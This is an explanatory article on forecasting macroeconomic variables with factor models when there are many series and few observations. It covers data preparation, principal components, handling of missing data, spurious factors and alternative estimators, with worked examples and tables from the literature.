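# Forecasting macroeconomic variables with factor models when there are many series and few observations

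## The forecasting problem and the factor model

A factor model is a statistical model that attributes the common movement of many time series to a few unobserved series, called factors. In macroeconomic forecasting, the observed series include industrial production, payrolls, retail sales, interest rates, share prices and consumer prices. Forecasters estimate the factors from these data and use them to predict a target such as output growth, employment or inflation. Central banks, financial institutions and statistical institutes use the method widely, according to the history of it in *Dynamic Factor Models* (Barigozzi and Hallin, 2023).

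Forecasters need factor models because economic data include many series with few observations each. Statistical agencies publish hundreds of series, but each has only one observation for every month or quarter since its records began. The table of predictors, or panel, has N series and T periods, and N can easily exceed T.

### Why a regression on everything fails

Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors over the sample. With 120 predictors and 40 quarters of data, this amounts to solving 40 equations in 120 unknowns. Unless the data are degenerate, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce all 40 past values of the target exactly, and the forecaster can change the coefficients in 80 independent directions without altering any fitted value. The forecast for the next quarter does change, because that quarter brings a new combination of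 predictor values. Two forecasters with the same data and the same perfect fit could publish growth forecasts of 3% and minus 3%, and the sample would give no reason to prefer either.

Cutting the list to fewer than 40 predictors restores a unique answer, though often a bad one. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact expected squared forecast error when the predictors are independent and normally distributed. With k predictors and T observations it is

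σ² × (1 + k / (T − k − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of whatever the chosen predictors would leave unexplained even if the forecaster had the true coefficients. The fraction is the price of estimating those coefficients. For T = 40 it grows like this:

| Predictors (k) | Expected squared error, as a multiple of σ² |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 2.05 |
| 30 | 4.33 |
| 35 | 9.75 |
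| 38 | 39 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |

Meanwhile, the fit inside the sample keeps improving, which is why people call this overfitting. Correlation among the predictors does not help either. If there are fewer than T predictors, and they are normally distributed and include everything relevant, the same formula holds whatever their correlations, provided none is an exact linear combination of the others.

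Beyond k = 41 the expected error becomes finite again if the forecaster chooses the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients. In the setting of Belkin and colleagues, this rule recovers on average only a share T/k of the signal, so with 120 predictors and 40 quarters it would lose two thirds of it. The rule can still beat a forecast that ignores the predictors. In their illustration, with 100 predictors and 40 observations, the formula gives an expected squared error of about 0.67, against 1.04 when the predictors are ignored. But the signal there is 25 times as large as the noise, and few macroeconomic targets are nearly that predictable.

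The forecaster could instead pick five good predictors and discard the rest, but it is hard to know which five to pick. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, take the example of inflation, which economists often predict from the strength of the economy. The unemployment rate, capacity utilisation and the gap between actual and potential output are all reasonable measures of that strength, but each also has movements unrelated to it, which affect any forecast that relies on that measure alone. Stock and Watson pool all the candidates so that these movements average out.

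### The two equations

The factor model makes pooling precise. Its first equation describes the panel:

x(i,t) = λ(i) · F(t) + e(i,t), for i = 1, …, N and t = 1, …, T.

Here x(i,t) is the value of series i in period t, usually after the forecaster has removed its trend and rescaled it. F(t) is the list of r factors in period t, with r much smaller than N. The loadings λ(i) are r coefficients that measure how strongly series i responds to each factor. The dot means "multiply each loading by its factor and add up the products". This sum is the common component of the series. The remainder, e(i,t), is the idiosyncratic component, such as the effect of a strike in one industry or a sampling error in one survey.

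The second equation links the factors to the target:

y(t+h) = α + γ · F(t) + φ(1) y(t) + … + φ(p) y(t−p+1) + ε(t+h).

The target is y, and h is the number of periods ahead being forecast. α is a constant, γ holds the r coefficients on the factors, and the φ terms are the p coefficients on the target's current and past values. ε(t+h) is the forecast error, which is unknown at time t. A factor forecast comes from putting estimated factors into this equation, estimating α, γ and the φs by least squares, and applying the estimated coefficients to the latest data.

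With two factors and one own lag, the forecaster estimates four coefficients instead of 120. For forecasts four quarters ahead, 40 quarters of data give 36 usable pairs of predictors and outcomes, since the last four quarters have no outcome yet, and a regression with four coefficients is manageable with 36 pairs. The first equation has 320 unknowns (240 loadings and 80 factor values), but the panel has 4,800 numbers from which to estimate them. A vector autoregression, the usual way to model several series jointly, has an equation for each series that includes lags of all the series. Barigozzi and Hallin count N(3N + 1)/2 parameters for N series with one lag, which is 21,660 for 120 series.

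The saving depends on an assumption about the idiosyncratic components. In an exact factor model, they are uncorrelated across series. *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics* (Stock and Watson, 2016) shows that the factors and a series' own history are then enough to forecast it, and the other N − 1 series add nothing. Real panels violate this assumption because answers from the same survey share measurement errors and series from the same sector share shocks. The approximate factor model therefore allows mild correlation among the idiosyncratic components, so some individual series may still help to forecast the target after the factors are included.

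There is surprisingly good evidence that a large economy has so few common drivers. Stock and Watson estimated a single factor from 58 quarterly series on American real activity and compared it with four aggregates left out of the estimation. The factor accounted for 73% of the variation in the detrended four-quarter growth of gross domestic product (GDP) and 92% of the variation in that of employment. These figures measure how well the factor tracks growth in the same period, though, and it may still forecast next year's growth poorly.

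### Why averaging works

Suppose there is one factor. Averaging the first equation over all N series at a given date gives the average loading times F(t), plus the average of the idiosyncratic components. If those components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, their average has variance 1/N. With 120 series, loadings of 1 and a factor with variance 1, the factor accounts for half the variance of each series and more than 99% of the variance of the average.

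Averaging removes much less noise when the idiosyncratic components are correlated. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the noise in the average would have a variance of about 0.11 instead of 0.008, so 120 series would reduce noise only as much as nine independent ones. Increasing the number of series to 1,000 would barely help. This is why the theory allows only limited correlation, and why fifty near-copies of one price index add less to a panel than fifty distinct series would.

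A plain average also fails when loadings have opposite signs. Unemployment falls when output rises, so a simple mean of the two could cancel the factor along with the noise. If there are several factors, the forecaster needs several averages, each with its own weights. The ideal weights are the loadings, which are unknown, so principal components are used to estimate them from the correlations in the panel.

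Stock and Watson (2002), in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, explain that if the loadings were known, many series would be enough to recover the factor at each date, and if the factors were known, many periods would be enough to recover the loadings. Since both are unknown, the number of series N and the number of periods T must both be large. They prove that as N and T grow, the factor forecast converges to the one a forecaster would make with the true factors and coefficients. This holds regardless of which grows faster, so N may exceed T. However, the theorem describes a limit and does not guarantee that the two forecasts will be close with only 40 quarters of data.

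### Rotation

No amount of data can determine the factors uniquely. For example, replacing two factors, F1 and F2, with their sum and difference leaves every series unchanged if the loadings are adjusted to match. In general, for any invertible r × r matrix Q, the factors QF(t) with loadings λ(i)Q⁻¹ have the same common components as F(t) with loadings λ(i). Economists say that the factors are identified only up to rotation, although Q may stretch as well as rotate.

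Rotating the factors does not change the forecast as long as all r factors stay in the equation. Suppose F1 = 2 and F2 = 1 in the latest quarter, with coefficients 0.5 and −0.2 in the forecasting equation. Their contribution to the forecast is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the equation instead uses their sum, 3, and their difference, 1, least squares gives coefficients of 0.15 and 0.35, and the contribution is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8. If a forecaster keeps only one factor, the forecast depends on which rotation that factor came from. Labels such as "the real activity factor" also need caution, because they describe one convenient rotation among many.

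### Origins

Economists had the idea of a common driver before they used factor models to study it. In their 1946 study of business cycles, Burns and Mitchell described a cycle as "expansions occurring at about the same time in many economic activities", followed by equally widespread downturns (quoted in Doz and Fuleky, 2019, *Dynamic Factor Models*). Their colleagues at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) tracked how widely an expansion had spread with diffusion indexes, which in their simplest form give the share of series that are rising. Factor analysis came from psychology, where Charles Spearman used it in 1904 to explain why scores on different mental tests are correlated. Sims and Sargent (1977), in *Business Cycle Modeling Without Pretending to Have Too Much A Priori Economic Theory*, and John Geweke in the same year applied it to economic time series by letting a series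 respond to past as well as current values of a factor. In Sims and Sargent's small system, two factors could explain 80% or more of the variance of major variables, including unemployment, industrial production growth and wholesale price inflation. One factor was associated mainly with the real variables and the other with prices.

Most of these early applications had a handful of series and many more periods than series. In 1983, Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild developed the theory for large panels, for use with asset returns, by allowing correlated idiosyncratic components and letting N grow along with T. Macroeconomists began using it around the turn of the century. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Diffusion Indexes*, estimated factors from a large panel by principal components and put them into a forecasting regression. The results of this NBER working paper appeared in two articles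 in 2002. They took the name from the old diffusion indexes, which also measure common movement. Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2000), in *The generalized dynamic-factor model*, independently combined Chamberlain and Rothschild's correlated idiosyncratic components with the lagged responses of Sims and Sargent, and built an index of current economic conditions for the European Union. Their original estimator smooths over both past and future observations, which is a problem at the end of the sample, where forecasts start.

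### The benchmark and the units of accuracy

A factor forecast is worth the trouble only if it improves on something simpler. The usual standard is the autoregression (AR), a forecast from the target's own past alone:

y(t+h) = α + φ(1) y(t) + … + φ(p) y(t−p+1) + ε(t+h).

The autoregression is the forecasting equation without the factors, so comparing the two measures what the panel adds. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, Stock and Watson chose p, the number of lags, from zero to six at each forecast date using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which trades fit against the number of coefficients. With p = 0, the forecast is the target's past average. The autoregression is a serious competitor when T is small because it has few coefficients to estimate and doesn't need a panel.

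Researchers compare the factor model with the autoregression by mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors, or by its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE). The relative MSE or relative RMSE is the factor model's figure divided by the autoregression's, so a value below 1 means the factor forecast is more accurate. Studies report either measure, and the same gain or loss looks larger in MSE because the relative MSE is the square of the relative RMSE. A relative RMSE of 0.90, a 10% improvement, is a relative MSE of 0.81, a 19% improvement. Similarly, a relative RMSE of 1.10 is a relative MSE of 1.21. In the best cases in Stock and Watson's article, the MSE fell by a third, which corresponds to a fall of about 18% in RMSE.

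### How short the panels are

The United States has the longest panels in common use. The St. Louis Fed publishes two databases modelled on those in the earlier literature, the monthly FRED-MD and the quarterly FRED-QD. The April 2026 version of FRED-MD had 126 series and 807 observations, from January 1959 to March 2026, and FRED-QD had 269 quarters, according to the *FRED-MD* and *FRED-QD* pages in the documentation of the forecasting package macroforecast. Even in US data, the number of series N can approach the number of observations T, since Stock and Watson's 2016 quarterly application used 207 series.

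Elsewhere, samples of 30 to 60 quarters are typical. In *Forecasting macroeconomic variables for the new member states of the European Union*, Marcellino, Banerjee and Masten studied ten countries, most of them former planned economies with many series but only short spans of reliable data. Their sample runs from the start of 1994 to the middle of 2002, a total of 34 quarters. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables Using Diffusion Indexes in Short Samples with Structural Change* treats the euro area in its early years and Slovenia as cases of short official series and likely structural change. In panels like these, N may be large enough to average out most of the idiosyncratic noise, but the loadings and the coefficients of the forecasting equation still have to be estimated from a few dozen observations, however many series there are.

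## Preparing the panel of series

Principal components are weighted averages of the series, so trends, seasonal patterns and data errors in the series pass into the estimated factors. A forecaster has to deal with these before estimating the factors, and some of the choices about how to do so noticeably change the forecasts.

### Choosing the series

In their diffusion-index article, Stock and Watson used 215 monthly American series, chosen by judgement to cover 14 categories, including output, employment, exchange rates and prices. They dropped only series with gross problems, such as a change of definition.

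Keeping definitions consistent over decades takes a lot of work. One oil price series began in 1946 and ended in 2013, and its replacement starts only in 1986, so anyone who wants 50 years of data must join the two. McCracken and Ng (2015) point out that two researchers with the same raw data can end up with different panels. They built the FRED-MD database so that data staff at the St. Louis Fed would make decisions about the data once for everybody.

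FRED-MD began with 134 series in eight groups: output and income, the labour market, housing, orders and inventories (with consumption), money and credit, interest and exchange rates, prices, and the stock market. The labour market has 32 series and the stock market four. The list changes when sources change. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD*, the bank added a stock-market volatility index in 2015, removed seven purchasing managers' survey series in 2016 at their publisher's request, and later dropped one money measure and one share index, which left 126 series in the April 2026 version. The loss of the survey series mattered because three of them had been among the ten series most closely tied to the first factor. The quarterly FRED-QD had 245 series in April 2026, and its file marks which ones to use for estimating factors, according to the macroforecast documentation.

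The series also need seasonal adjustment. Retail sales jump every December and building slows every winter, so a panel of unadjusted series would have a common factor that mostly follows the calendar. Agencies publish most series already adjusted, but it is worth checking. FRED-MD mistakenly included unadjusted claims for unemployment insurance until August 2015 and two unadjusted consumer price series until April 2017.

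### Logs and differences

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and the correlations between values a given number of periods apart stay the same over time. The level of industrial production is not stationary, because it grows, but its growth rate is roughly stationary. Forecasters usually remove a trend by taking first differences, which are the changes from one period to the next. First differences of a series' logarithm are approximately its growth rates.

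Stock and Watson took logs of nonnegative series that were not already rates or percentages, and then differenced most series once. They differenced the logs of price indexes twice, which leaves the change in inflation. FRED-MD assigns each series one of seven transformation codes:

| Code | Transformation | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Interest rate spreads, weekly hours |
| 2 | First difference | Interest rates, unemployment rate |
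| 3 | Second difference | A rate whose changes also drift |
| 4 | Log | Housing starts |
| 5 | First difference of log | Industrial production, payrolls |
| 6 | Second difference of log | Consumer prices, money stock |
| 7 | First difference of the percentage change | Bank reserves that can turn negative |

Here is code 6 applied to an invented price index. Multiplying the monthly log change by 1,200 gives inflation as an annual percentage rate. The last column is based on an assumed mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3 for the change in inflation over the whole sample.

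| Month | Index | Log | Inflation | Change in inflation | Standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 300.0 | 5.7038 | | | |
| February | 300.9 | 5.7068 | 3.6 | | |
| March | 302.4 | 5.7118 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| April | 303.0 | 5.7137 | 2.4 | −3.6 | −1.2 |

The target needs a transformation too. For industrial production h months ahead, Stock and Watson forecast (1200/h) × ln(IP(t+h)/IP(t)), the average annualised growth rate over the horizon. For prices, they forecast average inflation over the horizon minus the latest month's inflation.

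The choice of code is often debatable. Stock and Watson left the unemployment rate and capacity utilisation in levels, whereas FRED-MD differences both. Stock and Watson also found that forecasts were similar whether prices were differenced once or twice. In their later paper on FRED-QD, however, McCracken and Ng found that the choice of codes can contribute substantially to forecast accuracy.

Forecasters often use unit root tests to check whether shocks to a series have permanent effects, but these tests have little power in short samples. For example, if a stationary series retains 0.9 of each quarter's deviation from its mean in the next quarter, the standard error of that coefficient with 40 quarters of data is about 0.07 by the usual large-sample formula. With that much uncertainty, the test will often fail to distinguish 0.9 from 1. A forecaster with a short panel should therefore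 try more than one plausible set of transformation codes.

### Standardising and screening outliers

Principal components are the combinations of series with the most variance, so they depend on the units of each series. A series with a standard deviation of 10 has 100 times the variance of a series with a standard deviation of 1 and would dominate the first component. Forecasters therefore subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation. In a simulated out-of-sample forecast, they must compute both using only data up to the forecast date.

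A drawback of standardising is that it gives a series that is nearly all noise the same variance as one that follows the business cycle closely.

The standard outlier rule also comes from Stock and Watson. They treated an observation as missing if it lay more than 10 interquartile ranges from the series' median. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the change in inflation in the example had a median of 0 and an interquartile range of 4, the rule would remove only changes of more than 40 percentage points in either direction. For normally distributed data, the cut-off is about 13.5 standard deviations from the median, so the rule removes little besides coding errors and events such as strikes. It can still affect the model. McCracken and Ng found eight factors in FRED-MD after applying the rule and nine without it.

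The pandemic showed a weakness in the outlier rule. American payrolls fell by about 14% in April 2020, far beyond the cut-off, but the drop reflected a real shock that hit most of the economy at once. Deleting such observations discards movement that the series share, but keeping them lets a few months dominate the estimated loadings.

### Filling gaps with the EM algorithm

Series start late, end early or lose observations to outlier screening. The simplest response is to keep only the complete series. That left Stock and Watson with 149 of their 215, and in a short panel the loss can be worse, since many series may start a few years into the sample. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm keeps the incomplete series by alternating between estimating the factors and using them to fill the gaps. In McCracken and Ng's version it works like this:

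1. Standardise each series using its available observations, and put zero, its mean, in every gap.
2. Estimate the factors and loadings from the completed panel by principal components.
3. Replace each filled value with the series' estimated common component, its loadings times the factors for that date.
4. Convert the filled values back to original units, recompute each series' mean and standard deviation, and standardise again.
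5. Repeat from step 2 until the factor estimates stop changing.

Suppose a monthly growth series has a loading of 0.8 and the factor was −1.5 in the missing month. The filled value is 0.8 × −1.5 = −1.2 standard deviations from the mean. If growth averages 0.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the filled value is −0.4%. The next round starts from −0.4% instead of 0.2%, which slightly changes the factor and then the filled value.

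The values the algorithm fills in contain no idiosyncratic component, so a panel with many gaps appears to fit the factor model better than it does. The algorithm also cannot make up for a very short history. If a series has 10 observations, its loading is estimated from those 10 alone, however long the other series are.

The same method can combine monthly and quarterly data. When a stationary quarterly series is the average of three unobserved monthly values, Stock and Watson estimate each monthly value from the factors, then add the same correction to all three so that their average equals the published figure. If the factors imply 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the published figure is 0.9, the correction is 0.4 and the monthly estimates become 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2.

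Gaps can also appear in the middle of a series. During the federal government shutdown, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no consumer price data from 1 October to 12 November 2025. O'Trakoun (2025) reports in *Phantom Figures* that the October unemployment rate is also missing and that the bureau will not collect the data retroactively. Differencing widens such a gap because one missing price level removes two monthly inflation rates and three changes in inflation.

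The September and November price levels fix the total change over the two months, but the basic EM algorithm doesn't use this information to fill in the missing October 2025 CPI data. For its median and trimmed-mean inflation measures, the Cleveland Fed gave October and November the same monthly change (*Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data*, 2025). This keeps the two-month total correct, though the split between the months is arbitrary.

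### The ragged edge

Interest rates and share prices are available immediately, but agencies publish output, sales and inventories weeks or months later. The latest rows of the panel are therefore incomplete, which forecasters call the ragged edge. In the April 2015 version of FRED-MD, 12 series had missing values at the end. The price-earnings ratio for shares arrived about six months late, and consumer sentiment a year.

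The forecaster can end the panel at the last month for which every series is available. This is simple, but a single late series can then force the forecaster to discard several months of data on all the others. A common alternative is to shift each late series forward so that its latest value lines up with the latest month. This fills the last row of the panel, but the loadings are then estimated from rows that mix values from different months, and they change if the publication schedule does.

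The EM algorithm treats the ragged edge like any other gap. It estimates the latest factor from only the series that have arrived, so the estimate is noisier than for earlier months. If only 30 of 120 equally informative series have arrived, and their idiosyncratic components are independent, the noise variance is about four times as large as with the full panel. The early series are also unrepresentative, because they include many financial prices and few measures of production. A forecaster can reduce the noise by modelling how the factors evolve and combining the model's prediction with the new data, usually with the Kalman filter, but this adds parameters to estimate.

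Some newer models can use incomplete panels without first filling in missing values. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) trained a small neural network for macroeconomic forecasting that represents each missing value with a learned marker.

### When more series make the forecast worse

Averaging over more series reduces noise only if the new series are not too noisy. The average of 20 series with independent noise of variance 1 has a noise variance of 0.05. Adding 20 series with independent noise of variance 5 raises this to (20 × 1 + 20 × 5)/40² = 0.075, so the larger panel gives a worse estimate of the factor.

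In *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, Boivin and Ng (2006) studied this question using simulations and American data. In one set of simulations, adding a few noisy series improved the factor estimates, but their fitted results imply that the benefit peaked at about 11 noisy series. Correlation among the idiosyncratic components also reduced accuracy.

Boivin and Ng also showed by simulation that the mix of series matters even without correlated noise. They generated two factors and a target that depended only on the second. With 20 series driven by that factor, one estimated component forecast the target well, with an error measure of 0.28. When they added 20 series more strongly driven by the other factor, the first component tracked that factor instead, and the error rose to 1.07. Estimating two components reduced it to 0.30. Too many series of one kind can therefore leave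 the useful factor in a later component, so that a forecaster who keeps only one or two components misses it.

For the empirical test they used 147 monthly series from 1959 to 1998 and made simulated forecasts of four real variables and four price indexes 12 months ahead. In 115 of the series, the idiosyncratic component had a correlation above 0.5 with that of another series. Boivin and Ng dropped the series most correlated with others, which left 71, and then those with the second-highest correlations, which left 33. They also tried giving correlated series less weight, and using only one type of series. To measure the idiosyncratic correlations they first had to remove the common component, which they did once with six factors and once with three. The table gives average forecast errors relative to an autoregression with four lags:

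| Series used | Number | Real variables, six factors removed | Real variables, three removed | Prices, six removed | Prices, three removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 147 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Most correlated dropped | 71 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Second-most correlated also dropped | 33 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| As above, with the choice updated over time | 33 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
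| Correlated series given less weight | 147 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Interest rates, exchange rates, money and prices only | 46 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The 33 series beat the full panel for real variables when Boivin and Ng removed six factors, but did much worse when they removed three. They also made these selections using correlations from the whole sample, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have known. When they updated the selections using only data available at the time, the small panel roughly matched the large one for real variables and did slightly worse for prices. These results are good evidence that 33 series can be nearly enough, but they only weakly support the claim that dropping series improves forecasts.

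The largest gain came from changing the type of series. The 46 financial, monetary and price series gave the best forecasts of real activity, probably because they added information that was not in the target's own past, which the forecasting equation already included. These series were useless for forecasting prices. Choosing series for a particular target is a separate method, known as targeted predictors.

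Other evidence favours larger panels. Stock and Watson usually got better forecasts from all 215 of their series than from the 149 complete ones. For industrial production 12 months ahead, the relative MSE of their most general factor model was 0.57 with the full panel and 0.67 with the smaller one. The smaller panel sometimes did better, as with consumer prices 24 months ahead, where its relative MSE was 0.59, compared with 0.74 for the full panel. Eickmeier and Ziegler's meta-analysis found that larger panels improved forecasts but pre-selecting series did not.

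These results are consistent if most added series bring some new information and near-duplicates bring almost none. Two of the share price indexes in Boivin and Ng's panel had idiosyncratic components with a correlation of 0.99, so dropping one would lose very little information. The case for discarding a whole category of series is much weaker, unless the forecaster has a reason related to the target variable.

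### Spurious factors

Principal component analysis can produce apparently strong factors from series that have nothing in common. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, studied large panels of nonstationary series with no true factors. A few components explained nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors also selected a few.

The simplest case is a panel of independent random walks, which change by an unpredictable amount each period. A random walk drifts slowly, so it tends to end a sample well above or below where it began. A smooth curve that moves from high to low across the sample therefore fits many of the series quite well, with a positive loading for those that fell and a negative loading for those that rose. When the panel contains many long random walks with equally variable shocks, component k explains a share of 6/(πk)²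 of the variation. Although no shock affects more than one series, the first component explains 61% of the variation, the second 15% and the third 7%.

Differencing removes the problem in this case, because the changes in independent random walks are unrelated noise. With 120 such series and 40 quarters, the first component of the differenced panel would explain only about 6% of the variation. Onatski and Wang advise researchers always to compare results in levels with results in differences. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024) shows that the same problem arises with series that return to their means very slowly. Unemployment and interest rates in levels can behave this way, especially over a decade or less.

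But differencing can amplify measurement error. If a level contains independent measurement error with variance 1, its first difference contains error with variance 2 and its second difference error with variance 6. Differencing also removes slow movements that may matter for the forecast. McCracken and Ng found that the first factor from differenced data was too volatile to date business cycles, agreeing with the official recession dates only 65% of the time. The factor's running sum matched all the recession dates but still misclassified about a third of the expansions.

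Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, object to treating nearly identical series differently. A series that retains 99% of its value each month looks much like a random walk, yet the usual procedure differences only the random walk. They regress every series on a constant and a year of its own values ending two years earlier, then extract principal components from the residuals. This removes many kinds of trend without requiring a decision about how to transform each series. It also reduces outliers, because a two-year forecast error adds up many monthly shocks. In their example with occasional large shocks, the chance of a value more than four standard deviations from zero falls from 1.4% for one-month errors to 0.005% for two-year errors.

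The two-year version needs a long sample. In a panel of 40 quarters, it would lose 11 observations, leaving 29 to estimate five coefficients per series. The residuals would also be strongly correlated over time, which brings back the risk of spurious factors. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, the two-year version worked well with about 50 years of data. For shorter samples, they recommend one-year or one-month forecast errors, though one-month errors probably need a separate correction for outliers.

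## Extracting the factors and choosing how many

Most forecasters estimate the factors by principal components. The method is quick, needs no starting values and makes no assumption about how the factors evolve. Other methods use more information about timing or noise, but require estimating more parameters. With any of these methods, the forecaster must still decide how many factors to keep, and the usual rules for choosing often give different numbers in short panels.

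### The principal components algorithm

Principal components are the factors and loadings that make the sum of squared idiosyncratic components, over all series and periods, as small as possible. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of a matrix, which are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, give a version that suits short samples. For a standardised panel X with T rows and N columns, it works like this:

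1. Form the T × T matrix XX′/T. Each entry compares two periods by multiplying their values series by series, adding up the products and dividing by T. It is large when the two periods looked alike.
2. Find the r largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list of T numbers whose squares sum to 1.
3. Multiply each eigenvector by √T. This gives one estimated factor, with a value for every period and a variance of 1.
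4. Regress each series on the factors to obtain its loadings. The estimated factors are uncorrelated, so each loading is simply the average over time of the series multiplied by the factor.

When T is larger than N, it is quicker to use the N × N matrix X′X/T, which for standardised data is the correlation matrix. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the T × T matrix XX′/T and gives the same factors, apart from scale. With 120 series and 40 quarters, the forecaster works with a 40 × 40 matrix instead of a 120 × 120 one and can extract at most 39 components, because subtracting the means removes one dimension. An eigenvalue divided by N is the share of the panel's total variance that the component explains.

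Suppose four standardised series have pairwise correlations of 0.5. Multiplying the correlation matrix by a vector of equal weights returns the same vector times 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so 2.5 is an eigenvalue. The other three eigenvalues are 0.5 each. The first component therefore explains 2.5/4 = 62.5% of the variance, and its weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, are 0.5 on each series.

If the latest readings are 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. This sum has a variance of 2.5 over the sample, so dividing by √2.5 gives a unit-variance factor value of about 0.63. Each series has a loading of 0.79, so its common component is 0.79 × 0.63 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each reading leaves idiosyncratic components of 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.9.

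With only four series, the first principal component overstates how much they have in common. If a single factor with equal loadings produced correlations of 0.5 between the series, the factor would account for 50% of their variance, but the component would explain 62.5%. The extra 12.5 points are idiosyncratic noise that remains when only four series are averaged. With 100 such series, the component would explain 50.5%.

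The sign of a factor is arbitrary. A computer may return −0.63 instead of 0.63, and the sign can flip from one forecast date to the next. A change of sign, like any other rotation, leaves the forecast unchanged.

### Dynamic principal components

Ordinary principal components combine values from the same period, but a shock may affect housing permits this quarter and employment the next. In an example from Bai and Ng, a series depends on both F(t) and F(t−1). The ordinary method treats these current and lagged values of one underlying factor as two factors.

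Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2000) use dynamic principal components, which count a factor and its lags as one factor. Their method estimates how strongly the series move together at each frequency, from slow cycles to rapid fluctuations. It then finds the eigenvectors at each frequency and converts them into weights on past, current and future values of the series. This method can describe a panel with fewer factors, but its estimates are unreliable at the end of the sample because they depend on future values.

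In 2005 the same researchers published a one-sided version for forecasting. It uses the frequency-by-frequency estimates only to split the panel's covariances into common and idiosyncratic parts. The factors are then the combinations of current values with the highest ratio of common to idiosyncratic variance, so noisy series get less weight and no future data are needed.

The forecaster has to choose the number of underlying shocks, the number of factors and how much to smooth across frequencies. This is difficult with few observations because forty quarters provide only about 20 distinct frequencies, and the estimate at each one has to use information from neighbouring frequencies.

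### Kalman filter estimators

Catherine Doz, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin developed two estimators that model how the factors evolve. Their two-step estimator (2011) first uses principal components to estimate the loadings, the variance of each series' idiosyncratic component and a vector autoregression for the factors. It then holds these estimates fixed and re-estimates the factors with the Kalman filter, which predicts each period's factors from their past values and corrects the prediction using that period's data. Finally, a smoother revises the factor estimates using data from later periods.

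For example, suppose the autoregression predicts a factor value of 0.2 with an error variance of 0.3, while the series published so far imply 0.8 with an error variance of 0.1. The filter weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, which gives 0.65. It copes with the ragged edge by giving the published series less weight when fewer have arrived. If they also implied 0.8 earlier in the month, but with an error variance of 0.3, the estimate would be 0.5.

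Their quasi-maximum-likelihood estimator (2012) repeats the cycle until the likelihood stops rising, each time using the smoothed factors to re-estimate the loadings, variances and autoregression, then running the filter again. It is called "quasi" because the likelihood treats the idiosyncratic components as uncorrelated across series, which is usually false. Doz and colleagues proved that the factor estimates still converge to the true factors as N and T grow.

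Both estimators give noisy series less weight than principal components do. For example, two standardised series might have loadings of 0.9 and 0.45 and idiosyncratic variances of 0.19 and about 0.80. Principal components give the first series twice the weight of the second. The filter divides each loading by the idiosyncratic variance, which gives the first more than eight times the weight. This helps if the variances are accurate, but with 40 quarters they are only rough estimates. The autoregression also adds 32 coefficients when there are four factors and two lags.

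Hindrayanto, Koopman and de Winter (2014), in *Nowcasting and Forecasting Economic Growth in the Euro Area using Principal Components*, compared three factor models of quarterly GDP growth from 1992 to 2012, using 52 monthly predictors. One was a two-step model of this kind, to which they added lags of GDP growth. Another was a "collapsed" model, which puts the target and a few principal components, instead of all the series, into a small Kalman filter model and estimates it by maximum likelihood. The table shows MSE two quarters ahead, relative to an autoregression with two lags and averaged over models with one to four factors:

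| | Euro area | Germany | France | Italy | Spain | Netherlands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal components | 0.94 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Two-step Kalman filter | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Collapsed model | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The two-step model beat principal components for the euro area and three of the five countries, and the collapsed model was the best throughout. Some of the gain probably comes from using more recent data, since the principal components model discarded the latest months if any series lacked values for them. The monthly data went back to 1980, so even the first forecasts were based on about 12 years of observations.

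### Factors from autocovariances

Principal components identify a factor by how many series it moves. Another approach identifies factors by their persistence, using autocovariances (the covariances between the series' current values and their values some periods earlier). If the idiosyncratic components can't be predicted from their own past or each other's, they contribute nothing to the true autocovariances, even if they are strongly correlated within a period.

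The standard estimator multiplies each autocovariance matrix by its own transpose, adds up the results for several lags, and takes the leading eigenvectors as loadings. In *Weight-calibrated estimation for factor models of high-dimensional time series*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) insert a weight matrix built from the panel's leading principal components between each autocovariance matrix and its transpose. At each lag, this amounts to regressing every series on lagged principal components while requiring all the predictions to come from the same r combinations of those components. Their estimator therefore favours factors that help predict the panel. It tolerates some persistence in the noise, but it fails if the factors have no persistence.

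In their simulations, the new estimator did best when the factors were relatively weak. Principal components recovered the loadings slightly better when the factors were strong and there were 200 or 400 series.

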